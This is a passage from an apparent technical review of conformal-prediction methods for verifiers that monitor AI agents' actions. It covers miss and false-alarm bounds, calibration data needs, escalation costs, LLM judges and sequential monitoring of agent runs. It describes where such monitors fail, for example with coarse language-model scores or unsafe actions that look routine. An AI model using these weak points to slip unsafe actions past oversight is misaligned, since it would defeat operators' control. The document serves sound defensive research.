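Consider a more useful verifier in a system that handles 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 are unsafe. The operator sets α_unsafe = 5% and α_safe = 2%. Assume that the actual error rates match these exactly, that 30% of unsafe actions and 8% of safe ones get ambiguous sets, and that no sets are empty.

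| | Accepted | Rejected | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 130 | 60 | 200 |
| Safe | 8,820 | 196 | 784 | 9,800 |
| All | 8,830 | 326 | 844 | 10,000 |

The two tolerances determine the 10 misses and the 196 false alarms, while the number of escalations, 844, depends on how well the verifier separates safe from unsafe actions. About 7% of the escalated actions are unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic or among the accepted actions (0.1%).

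Although the system blocks only 2% of safe actions, most of the actions it blocks are safe (196 of 326), because safe actions are much more common. The 5% and 2% therefore don't give the share of automatic decisions that are wrong, and they don't cover reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer approves some of the 60 unsafe actions in the queue, those add to the 10 that the verifier accepted.

Reducing α_unsafe from 5% to 2.5% would lower the cutoff for acceptance and cut the misses from 10 to 5. Reviewers would get 5 more unsafe actions, along with every safe action between the old and new cutoffs. If there were 300 such safe actions, catching each additional unsafe action would take about 60 extra reviews, even if reviewers made no mistakes.

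### The price in escalations

Tests on real data show both the improved coverage and the extra work. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov trained models to predict properties of chemical compounds, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives averages over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Property | Share of rare label | Coverage of rare label, one threshold | Coverage of rare label, separate thresholds | Average set size, one → separate |
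|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibits an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Enters the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggers a cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Fails clinical trials through toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

With two labels, an average set size of 1.75 means that at least three quarters of the sets contain both. Separate thresholds therefore improved coverage of the rarest label in the table mostly by producing sets that don't choose between the labels. The figures in that row are also imprecise, because each test set had only about 28 toxic compounds.

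The single threshold failed on the brain data with three types of model. Coverage of the rare label was 63–72% for a random forest, a graph neural network and a language model trained on chemical formulas. Many of the confident errors involved ordinary molecules. In one split, the random forest was confidently wrong about 9 of the 13 rare-label compounds built on a plain benzene ring, a structure common to both labels. For a verifier, the equivalent would be an unsafe action that looks routine.

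*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, July 2026) presents a much larger benchmark, with 15 datasets on subjects such as credit, fraud, disease and machine failure. Singh and colleagues combined seven types of model with three treatments of the models' probabilities and ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs in total. The coverage target was again 90%.

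| Method | Coverage of rare label | Escalation rate | Tabulated cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff tuned to costs, no reviews | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| One conformal threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Two conformal thresholds | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Two thresholds with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

The coverage results agree with the theory and with the chemical data. On truck failure records, where only 1.7% of items had the rare label, gradient-boosted models covered 0.8% of failures with one threshold shared by both labels and 89.8% with a separate threshold for each. On average, using two thresholds tripled both the coverage of the rare label and the escalation rate. The cost-controlled variant sent nearly three quarters of all items to a human, and few operators could review that share of an agent's routine actions.

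The cost figures are less reliable. A miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, but the average cost of 0.021 per item can't include a normal charge for reviews. With 71.9% of items escalated, a review would have to cost less than 0.03 to fit within that average, even if the system made no mistakes. At 0.5 per review, reviews alone would add 0.36 per item, making this method more expensive than the cutoff without reviews.

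Singh and colleagues also give a formula for the break-even cost of a review, above which escalation no longer saves money. It is the reduction in the cost of mistakes divided by the escalation rate. In the daily example, suppose a verifier with a single cutoff and no reviewers would accept 40 unsafe actions and block 400 safe ones. With the same costs of 10 and 1, its mistakes would cost 40 × 10 + 400 = 800, compared with 10 × 10 + 196 = 296 for the two-threshold system. The 844 reviews therefore save 504, so the break-even cost is about 0.60 per review if the reviewers are always right.

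Singh and colleagues report that the break-even cost rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rises from 5 to 50. They find that, under their standard settings, escalation still saves money if reviewers are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases. But if the tabulated costs exclude reviews, the same formula gives a break-even cost of only (0.340 − 0.143) / 0.383 = 0.51 for two thresholds when a miss costs 10.

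The baseline's reported cost is also inconsistent. At a review cost of 0.5, the text reports a cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled method and 0.510 for the tuned cutoff, a 39% reduction. The table lists the tuned cutoff's cost as 0.340, which would make the reduction only 8%. The tuned cutoff never uses reviewers, so its cost shouldn't rise with the review cost.

The text and the table also give conflicting results for isotonic regression, a method for correcting a model's probabilities. According to the text, it made sets smaller for random forests and lowered the escalation rate by 6.8 points. In the table, it raised the escalation rate for random forests from 26.2% to 41.3%. The benchmark is good evidence that separate thresholds restore coverage of the rare label, but its cost savings need checking before anyone uses them in a budget.

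### How many unsafe examples are needed

The threshold for "unsafe" depends only on the unsafe calibration items. A finite threshold needs at least 1/α_unsafe − 1 of them, which is 19 when α_unsafe is 5%, 99 when it is 1% and 999 when it is 0.1%. With fewer, "unsafe" enters every set, so the system can't accept any action. It can still reject actions whose set is {unsafe}, and it escalates the rest.

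With the minimum number of unsafe calibration items, the threshold is the highest of their scores, so the system accepts an action only if its p is lower than the p of every one of those items. One unsafe item to which the verifier gave a probability of 0.1%, or one safe item that an expert mislabelled as unsafe, can stop nearly all automatic acceptance.

The number of unsafe items also determines how far the miss rate is likely to stray from its average. With 200 unsafe items and α_unsafe = 5%, coverage of unsafe actions follows a Beta(191, 10) distribution if the items are independent and the scores have no ties. The miss rate has a mean of about 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. In the daily example, 1.5 points is 3 misses a day, so one calibration set might lead to an average of 7 misses a day and another to 13. These are the figures for α_unsafe = 5%:

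| Unsafe calibration items | Standard deviation of miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 23% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 13% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 6% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | under 0.2% |

With 200 items, there is a 45% chance that the miss rate is above 5%. An operator who finds this unacceptable can use a stricter version described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which keeps the miss rate below α_unsafe for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 200 items, the threshold becomes the 195th score instead of the 191st. This lowers the chance of exceeding 5% to about 6%, but leads to more escalations. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a similar adjustment, on the grounds that the standard guarantee provides little information about actual coverage when calibration data are scarce.

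The stricter version needs more unsafe items before the system can accept anything. The last column shows how many randomly chosen actions the operator would have to label, on average, to find the number of unsafe items in the second column if 2% of actions are unsafe.

| α_unsafe | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 90% confidence | Actions to label for the average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
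| 5% | 19 | 45 | 950 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 49,950 |

Labelling only the actions that the verifier already rates as suspicious would invalidate the guarantee, although it would be quicker. Unsafe actions found this way have high p and so low scores. The threshold would be too low, and the system would accept more than the permitted share of the unsafe actions that look harmless.

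Some methods try to set a threshold for a label that has no calibration data. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates the threshold from the model's own parameters, using labels that do have data to learn the relationship. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised coverage of the worst-covered label by about 6 points without making the sets larger on average. But it guarantees only overall coverage, so it can't bound the miss rate for a new kind of unsafe action.

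### Bounding false alarms instead

Safe examples are much easier to collect than unsafe ones, and an operator can use them alone to control how often the system interferes with legitimate activity. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, October 2026) does this for email. The system gives each email a suspicion score, then converts the score into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails. A low p-value means the score would be unusually high for a legitimate email.

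Emails with a p-value above 0.10 go through automatically. Lower values send the email to an analyst, then to a specialist, and at 0.005 or below the system blocks it. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails get any intervention and at most 0.5% get blocked. The method tests only the label "safe", so it gives no guarantee about how many malicious emails go through.

The researchers tested a 1% cutoff on 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam. They compared the conformal cutoff with one chosen on separate validation data. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the system flags.

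| Model | False alarms, ordinary cutoff | False alarms, conformal | Recall, ordinary cutoff | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With the conformal cutoff, all three models met the 1% limit on false alarms, but GPT-4o missed 44% of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject it for this use.

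Much of the loss comes from coarse scores. BERT produced 1,176 different values, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o 10, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A cutoff can't separate emails with the same score, so a small change in the target can do nothing or move a large block of emails at once. Claude's results were identical at limits of 1% and 5%. Two standard ways of correcting probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, led to the same decisions as the ordinary cutoff for both language models, because neither method can separate emails with tied scores.

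When the researchers ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three answers for each email, the number of different scores rose from 33 for a single such run to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random gave even higher recall, 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so an analyst could see the same email pass one day and trigger a review the next.

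Coarse scores could be worse for a bound on missed unsafe actions. If a language model gave 10% of unsafe actions its lowest possible score, a system allowed to miss at most 5% of unsafe actions (α_unsafe = 5%) would have to include "unsafe" in the prediction set for that score and every higher one, so it couldn't accept any action.

With BERT and a simulated phishing rate of 2%, the conformal cutoff reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, which saves 25 reviews (95% confidence interval: 10 to 43). But the ordinary cutoff was already within the 1% limit, and the conformal one was just a little stricter. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a plain cutoff could produce the same decisions if someone knew where to set it. Calibration lets the operator find such a cutoff before deployment, using only legitimate emails.

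## How often automatic decisions are wrong, and how to bound it

Even with 95% label coverage, fewer than 95% of the automatic decisions can be right. Coverage is measured over all prediction sets, including the ambiguous ones. With two labels, an ambiguous set always contains the true label, so all the errors fall on the other sets.

Suppose a verifier with α = 5% checks 1,000 actions and produces 600 ambiguous sets, 400 singletons and no empty sets. About 50 of the 1,000 sets omit the true label, and these must all be singletons because an ambiguous set contains both labels. The error rate among the automatic decisions is therefore about 50/400, or 12.5%, rather than the 5% an operator might expect.

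Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the general relation, which several earlier papers had stated in conflicting forms. An ambiguous set never omits the true label, an empty set always does, and a singleton does so with an unknown probability. When the overall error rate is exactly α,

α = P(empty) + P(wrong | singleton) × P(singleton)

and therefore

P(wrong | singleton) = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton)

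Empty sets lower the result because they account for some of the errors. If 30 of the 1,000 sets were empty and the other 970 were singletons, only 20 of the 970 (2.1%) would be wrong. With more than two labels, the formula gives an upper limit, since a set with several labels can also omit the true label.

Choosing a smaller α does not always make the automatic decisions more reliable, because it reduces the number of both singletons and errors. If α = 2% left only 100 singletons among the 1,000 actions, 20 of them (20%) would be wrong. This can happen when a verifier's confidence is as high for its mistakes as for its correct answers.

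### Estimating the error rate without labels

The formula contains two unknown probabilities, but an operator can estimate both by counting prediction sets. For n new actions, of which e get empty sets and s get singletons, the estimated error rate among singletons is

(nα − e) / s

For example, if a verifier with α = 10% checks 2,000 actions and produces 50 empty sets and 1,950 singletons, the estimated error rate among the singletons is (200 − 50)/1,950, or 7.7%. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether any of the 2,000 actions was safe. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting the estimate against the abstention rate for every α to see which combinations of the two a verifier can achieve.

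Some combinations of abstention rate and error rate are unattainable. With a simple nearest-neighbour model on chemical compound data, at most about 40% of the sets were singletons, so the system would abstain on at least about 60% of compounds whatever the α. Two values of α sometimes gave the same abstention rate but different error rates, and the smaller α is then the better choice. The estimate also becomes noisy when α is large, because many sets are then empty and few are singletons.

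The formula is exact only if the system learns the true label after every prediction, adds it to its data, and breaks ties between scores at random. Few verifiers work this way. If a verifier is calibrated only once, its actual error rate depends on the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration items and α = 5%, that rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If only 40% of sets are singletons, the standard deviation of the error rate among singletons is about 1.7 points, because the deviation is divided by 0.4.

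Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore give a second version for a verifier calibrated once. The operator computes the prediction sets at a stricter level, α − √(ln(1/δ)/2h), where h is the number of calibration items and δ is the tolerated chance that the calibration set leads to an overall error rate above α. With h = 1,000, δ = 10% and α = 5%, the stricter level is 1.6%. At least 90% of calibration sets then lead to an overall error rate of 5% or less.

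The appendix next bounds the error rate among singletons by subtracting the share of empty sets from the stricter level of 1.6% and dividing the result by the share of singletons. This looks like a slip, because the premise limits the overall error rate only to 5%. If a quarter of the sets are singletons and none are empty, the bound is 5/25 = 20%, not 6.4%. An exact calculation with the Beta distribution would allow a level of about 4.1% instead of 1.6%, which would leave fewer ambiguous sets.

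Because the estimate uses no labels, it can't reveal that a verifier has gotten worse. If agents start proposing a new kind of unsafe action and the verifier classifies it as safe with high confidence, the number of singletons goes up, so the estimate falls even though the true error rate is rising.

The estimate works for separate groups of actions if the operator can recognise the group without knowing the true label and has calibrated each group separately. These invented figures use α = 5% for both groups, with no empty sets:

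| | Actions | Singletons | Expected errors | Error rate among singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 300 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Reading files | 1,700 | 1,530 | 85 | 5.6% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,590 | 100 | 6.3% |

Overall, 6.3% of automatic decisions are wrong, but the rate for decisions about deletions is a quarter. The operator can't use the same method to get separate error rates for truly safe and truly unsafe actions, because they don't know how many of the empty sets and singletons come from each group.

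### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, the system allowed 5% of unsafe actions and blocked 2% of safe ones. Its automatic decisions were wrong at very different rates.

| | Automatic decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,830 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Rejected | 326 | 196 | 60% |
| Both | 9,156 | 206 | 2.25% |

The average error rate of 2.25% is close to the rate for acceptances only because acceptances outnumber rejections 27 to 1. An engineer who looks into blocked actions will find that most were harmless and may start to ignore the verifier, even though it meets both of its limits.

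Unlike the class-conditional limits, these shares depend on how common unsafe actions are. If 4% of actions were unsafe instead of 2%, and the verifier accepted and rejected the same fraction of each kind as before, the share of rejections that are wrong would fall to 42% and the share of acceptances that are wrong would double to 0.2%.

### The case against selecting by set size

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, argue against using conformal prediction to pick out trustworthy predictions. They had come across medical studies that kept only the singletons to raise accuracy. They concede that singletons are often more accurate than other predictions, but say this is because neural networks tend to be right when they are confident. A hospital could get the same benefit by keeping the most confident predictions, without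 computing any sets.

They illustrate the lack of control with two imaginary binary classifiers. Both have a label coverage of 90%.

| Correct singletons | Wrong singletons | Ambiguous sets | Error rate among singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The classifier in the lower row is wrong every time it commits itself to an answer, yet it meets the same guarantee.

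Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. On photographs of seven skin conditions, coverage was close to the target overall but varied a good deal with set size. Singletons contained the true label more often than the target required, the opposite of the 12.5% example. This can happen with seven labels because larger sets can also miss the true label. When the researchers grouped the conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets at high coverage contained both kinds, so they gave a doctor little help.

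The objection is right that α does not control the error rate among singletons. The singleton formula also shows this, since it gives error rates of 11% and 100% for the two classifiers. But an operator could tell the classifiers apart without labels, because 10% of the first one's sets are ambiguous, compared with 90% of the second's. Mehrtens and colleagues remark that confident predictions would do just as well, which agrees with the earlier comparison of sets and cutoffs for binary verifiers.

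The objection is weaker against a verifier with a separate threshold for each label, because its bound on the miss rate holds even if every singleton it produces is wrong. But that bound doesn't help an operator decide how far to trust an acceptance or rejection the system has already made.

### Choosing a cutoff that bounds the error rate

An operator can bound the error rate among automatic decisions directly by testing possible confidence cutoffs on labelled data. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a method of this kind instead of selecting by set size. It needs only a confidence score, such as the probability the verifier gives its preferred label.

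1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, for example 2%, and the tolerated chance δ that the method fails, for example 5%.
2. List the possible cutoffs before looking at the calibration labels, from strictest to most lenient.
3. At the strictest cutoff, count how many calibration items the system would decide automatically and how many of those decisions would be wrong.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. It is the largest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
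5. If the bound is at or below the target, go on to the next cutoff. If not, stop and use the last cutoff that passed.

The upper bound on the error rate comes from the binomial distribution. With 5 errors in 500 automatic decisions, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%. A verifier with a true error rate of 2.1% would make 5 or fewer errors in 500 decisions about 5% of the time.

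Here is the procedure on 2,000 invented calibration items with a target of 2%:

| Cutoff | Decided automatically | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 900 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 12 | 1.1% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 1,350 | 20 | 1.5% | 2.1% | Stop |
| 0.85 | 1,600 | 21 | 1.3% | 1.9% | Not tested |

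The operator uses a cutoff of 0.95, which automates 55% of items. The cutoff of 0.85 would have passed on its own, but the search ended before reaching it. If the operator had gone by the observed error rates alone, it would have chosen 0.85 and automated 80% of items, with much less certainty that the true error rate is under 2%.

The rule about stopping is called fixed-sequence testing, and it lets the operator test many cutoffs without correcting for their number. Suppose some cutoffs on the list have a true error rate above 2%. The procedure can end on one of them only if the first such cutoff passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%, so later tests can't add to this risk. If the operator instead tested 100 cutoffs and kept the most lenient one that passed, the usual (Bonferroni) correction would require each test to use a failure probability of 0.05%.

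The limit on the error rate holds even if the error rate does not fall steadily as the cutoff gets stricter, or if confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In the latter case, the search may stop early and leave more work for reviewers.

The price of the bound is labelled data. This table gives the number of automatic decisions in the calibration data needed for a 95% upper bound of 1%:

| Errors among them | Decisions needed |
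|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Any other method that gives the same guarantee for every possible verifier also needs at least 299 calibration items before it can allow automatic decisions. Suppose a verifier's true error rate is a tiny amount above 1% at every cutoff. It has a better than 5% chance of making no errors on 298 calibration items. A method that allowed automatic decisions after that result would violate its guarantee more than 5% of the time, so it has to escalate everything until it has more data.

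A stricter cutoff makes the shortage of data worse because it leaves fewer calibration items above it. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to medical images, the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they discarded more predictions. On the tumour images, discarding more than about 40% of predictions raised the guaranteed accuracy further only with far more than 1,000 calibration images.

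### Wrong decisions as a share of what?

A guarantee can limit errors as a percentage of all items, of the items the system accepts, or of the items that are truly unsafe. In the daily example, the 10 misses are a very different percentage of each group.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(accepted and unsafe) | 10 / 10,000 | 0.1% |
| P(unsafe, given accepted) | 10 / 8,830 | 0.11% |
| P(accepted, given unsafe) | 10 / 200 | 5% |

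The top two rows are almost equal here because accepted items make up most of the traffic. They can differ widely when the system decides few items automatically. If a verifier accepts only 100 of 10,000 actions and all 100 are unsafe, the joint probability that an action is accepted and unsafe is 1%, while the conditional probability that an accepted action is unsafe is 100%.

The joint probability is much easier to control because it never falls as the cutoff is relaxed. A more lenient cutoff can only add wrong acceptances. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, relies on this property for its usual guarantee.

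Loosening the cutoff can raise or lower the error rate among automatic decisions. If a strict cutoff automates 100 items with 5 errors and a more lenient one automates 1,000 with 20 errors, the number of errors quadruples while the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Without a one-way relation between the cutoff and the error rate, a search for a cutoff with a low observed error rate may find one whose rate was low by chance on the calibration data. The step-by-step test therefore needs an upper bound and a fixed order.

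As with label coverage, a system that accepts everything can meet a 5% limit on the error rate among automatic decisions when only 2% of actions are unsafe. A useful limit would apply only to acceptances and be well below 2%. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of accepted actions are unsafe, experts must check 1,497 randomly chosen accepted actions and find them all safe. For a limit of 0.1%, the number is 2,995.

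### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge which of two texts is better. A judgement counts as right if it matches the human preference, or the majority preference where several people have judged the same pair. The system starts with the cheapest model, Mistral-7B, and passes the comparison to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 whenever the current model's confidence is below its cutoff. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its cutoff, the system makes no judgement, and a human would have to decide.

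The researchers calibrated a separate cutoff for each model, using the comparisons that the earlier models had left undecided. The whole system's error rate is a weighted average of the three models' error rates, so it can't be higher than the worst of them. To make all three bounds hold at once with 90% confidence, the researchers split the 10% chance of failure equally among the three models' tests.

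Much depends on the quality of the confidence score. On one benchmark, GPT-4's probabilities were far too high, and its confidence differed from actual agreement by about 22 points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points by having the model imitate several annotators. For each of five people, they showed the model five of that person's choices and asked it to predict the next one. They then averaged the probabilities across the five people.

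The full system was compared with a simpler method that used GPT-4 alone and took the most lenient cutoff whose observed error rate met the target. The figures are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the data, with about 400 to 500 calibration items in each.

| Task | Target agreement | Automation rate, simple method | Automation rate, full system | Runs that met the target, simple method | Runs that met the target, full system |
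|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 47.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 60.9% | 63.2% | 54.4% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for AI judges | 80% | 42.9% | 42.6% | 56.5% | 90.2% |

The simple method met the target in only about half of the runs, as expected from a cutoff with no margin for chance. The full system met it in just over 90% of runs, as guaranteed, at almost the same automation rate. The two additional models helped maintain that rate, since a safety margin on GPT-4 alone would have lowered it.

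Relying on the models' stated confidence alone worked much worse. When GPT-4 judged only the pairs of chatbot answers for which its stated confidence was at least 85%, it judged 95.2% of all pairs but met the target of 85% agreement in only 0.1% of runs.

Higher targets quickly increase the number of comparisons left for people. In another test on chatbot answers, the calibration data and the test data came from different chatbots:

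| Target agreement | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100% |
| 75% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 31.8% |

The system still met each target in more than 90% of runs. Raising the agreement target from 80% to 90% halved the errors among automatic judgements but increased the escalation rate from 28% to 68%.

People also found the escalated comparisons harder. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on these comparisons, versus 90.2% on those the system decided. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority on nearly one in five escalated comparisons.

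### More than two candidates

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to judges that pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 texts. Confidence is a poorer guide to correctness when there are many candidates, because the probability is spread over them. With 20, a judge's highest probability may be low even when the choice is easy.

The method has two stages. The first ranks the candidates by probability and uses conformal prediction to find a fixed number k such that the top k contain the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. The second measures how far the judge's choice is ahead of the others on this shortlist and uses fixed-sequence testing to set the lead required for an automatic decision. With a 10% error limit at each stage, the target agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

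The combined guarantee needs an additional assumption. Conformal prediction limits how often, across all items, the shortlist omits the favourite, but the system decides only the items on which the judge gives one option a clear lead. Li and colleagues assume that omissions become rarer as the required lead increases. Their data support this, but it may not hold for another judge or task.

These are their results for summaries with ten candidates:

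| Judge | Method | Automation rate | Runs that met 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | No abstention | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One stage | 50% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Two stages | 64% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, then Llama-3-70B, then GPT-OSS-120B | Two stages | 81% | 94.2% |

The two-stage method automates more decisions than the one-stage method and meets the target more often. Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage method's failures to the weak relation between confidence and agreement, but this explanation is doubtful because fixed-sequence testing doesn't need that relation to keep its guarantee. If the one-stage method had followed the procedure exactly, poor confidence scores should have lowered its automation rate without making it less reliable.

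Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with each other. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, one version of the one-stage method had an average agreement of 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over the 1,000 runs. In the same row, 47.6% of runs are listed as exceeding 81%, but with that average and spread, at most about 13% could have, even allowing for rounding. The comparison with the one-stage method therefore needs an independent check.

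The shortlist doesn't help when a verifier has only two labels, because listing one label would decide every item in the first stage and listing both would exclude nothing. The method is better suited to choosing among several proposed actions or repairs.

### Controlling errors in a batch

A system that judges many items at once can adjust its strictness to the batch. Conformal selection does this by combining conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of false findings when testing many hypotheses. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version.

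Suppose an agent submits ten actions together, and the operator wants at most 5% of the accepted ones to be unsafe on average. The verifier computes each action's p-value for "unsafe" from the unsafe calibration items. A low p-value means that few of those items looked as safe as the action does. The system sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/10, the second with 5% × 2/10, and so on. It accepts every action up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

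| Place | p-value for "unsafe" | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No |
| 8–10 | 0.300 or more | up to 0.050 | No |

The system accepts four actions. A class-conditional threshold with α_unsafe = 5% would drop "unsafe" from the prediction sets of the six actions with a p-value of at most 0.05. The system's stricter guarantee therefore sends two more actions to a reviewer.

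Conformal selection with a 5% limit never accepts an action with a p-value above 5%, so it also keeps the class-conditional bound on the miss rate. That bound matters when only 2% of actions are unsafe, because accepting every action would already meet the 5% limit on the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. When few actions in the batch look safe, the method needs many unsafe calibration items. For example, accepting a single action out of 100 requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, which is possible only with at least 1,999 unsafe calibration items.

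InfoSP, the main method of Gazin and colleagues, applies the same idea to prediction sets. The operator defines which sets are informative, for example those that don't contain every label. The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of the informative sets it reports omit the true label. For a binary verifier without empty sets, this limits the error rate among singletons.

It can work by repeated tightening. The system computes all the sets at level α and counts the informative ones. It then multiplies α by their share of the batch, recomputes the sets at this stricter level and counts again, until the number stops changing. With α = 5% and 1,000 actions, the rounds might go like this:

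| Round | Level | Singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 400 |
| 2 | 2% | 250 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 200 |
| 4 | 1% | 190 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 190 |

The result fits the singleton formula. At a level of 0.95%, about 9.5 of the 1,000 sets omit the true label, and 9.5 errors among 190 singletons give an error rate of 5%. InfoSP in effect searches for the level at which the error rate among singletons equals the target. In this example, lowering the error rate from 12.5% to 5% cuts the automation rate from 40% to 19%, so reviewers get 810 actions instead of 600.

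A variant called InfoSCOP is designed to reduce this drawback. It uses part of the calibration data to screen out items that are unlikely to get an informative set, then calibrates on similar items among those that remain. This can help considerably when the aim is to exclude one particular label, such as "unsafe". Gazin and colleagues found that it may not help when the aim is only to avoid sets that contain every label, and the smaller calibration set can make it slightly worse.

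These methods suit a nightly check of finished work better than an agent waiting for permission to act. The system has to collect a full batch of actions before deciding, because whether it accepts one depends on the others. The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over batches, so an individual batch can have a much higher error rate than the target. A batch in which the system decides nothing counts toward that average as having no errors.

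### Producing more singletons

Another way to reduce escalations is to change the nonconformity score, as Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026) do with SOCOP in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*. Most work on small prediction sets tries to minimize their average size, but a set with two labels may need human review just as much as one with five. SOCOP therefore aims to minimize the probability of getting more than one label, plus a small penalty for size. For each item, a label's score is the smallest weight on coverage at which the benefit of adding the label outweighs the increase in that total.

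The usual calibration step then gives the same label coverage guarantee as it does with any other score. In tests on images and on multiple-choice questions for language models, SOCOP increased the frequency of singletons, sometimes by over 20%, and made the average set only slightly larger.

SOCOP does not bound the error rate among those singletons, and it can help only verifiers with more than two labels. With two labels, {safe, unsafe} is the only set with more than one label, and SOCOP's score ranks the calibration items in the same order as one minus the predicted probability. Conformal prediction depends only on this ranking, so the two scores produce identical prediction sets.

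### Checking the same agent run many times

All the guarantees so far concern one decision per item, or one batch. A verifier that monitors an agent may check every step of a long run, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with each check. If it wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps and the mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 64% of safe runs that last 50 steps. Reducing the limit to 0.04% per step would keep the share of safe runs interrupted to 2%, but each check would need at least 2,499 safe calibration items and would catch far fewer unsafe steps.

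A sequential test can accumulate evidence over the run by updating a value that starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies the value by the probability of the verifier's score in an unsafe run divided by its probability in a safe run, both given the earlier steps. For example, a score that is twice as likely in unsafe runs as in safe ones doubles the value.

For a safe run, this works like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching $50. So a system that interrupts a run when the value reaches 50 will interrupt at most 2% of safe runs, however long they last. Six suspicious steps in a row would trigger an interruption if each doubled the value (2⁶ = 64), but the effect of a single suspicious step would usually cancel out. E-valuator, a method published in December 2025, uses this kind of sequential testing to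 turn a verifier's scores into decisions with a limited false alarm rate.

The limit on false alarms does not limit how many unsafe runs continue to the end. To limit misses, the operator can invert the fraction and let the agent act without review only after the value reaches 20, which at most 5% of unsafe runs would ever do. Until then, a person would have to approve the agent's actions or the system would have to restrict it to harmless ones. Even if each step looked twice as likely in a safe run as in an unsafe one, reaching 20 would take five steps.

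## Which ambiguous cases a human can resolve

An ambiguous set doesn't show why the verifier can't decide, or whether a person would do any better. Each of these four actions could have a 40% probability of being unsafe, and each would then get the same set:

| Proposed action | Why the verifier can't decide | What would settle it | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a directory of old logs | It is a close call that depends on whether a backup exists | Looking for the backup | Reviewer |
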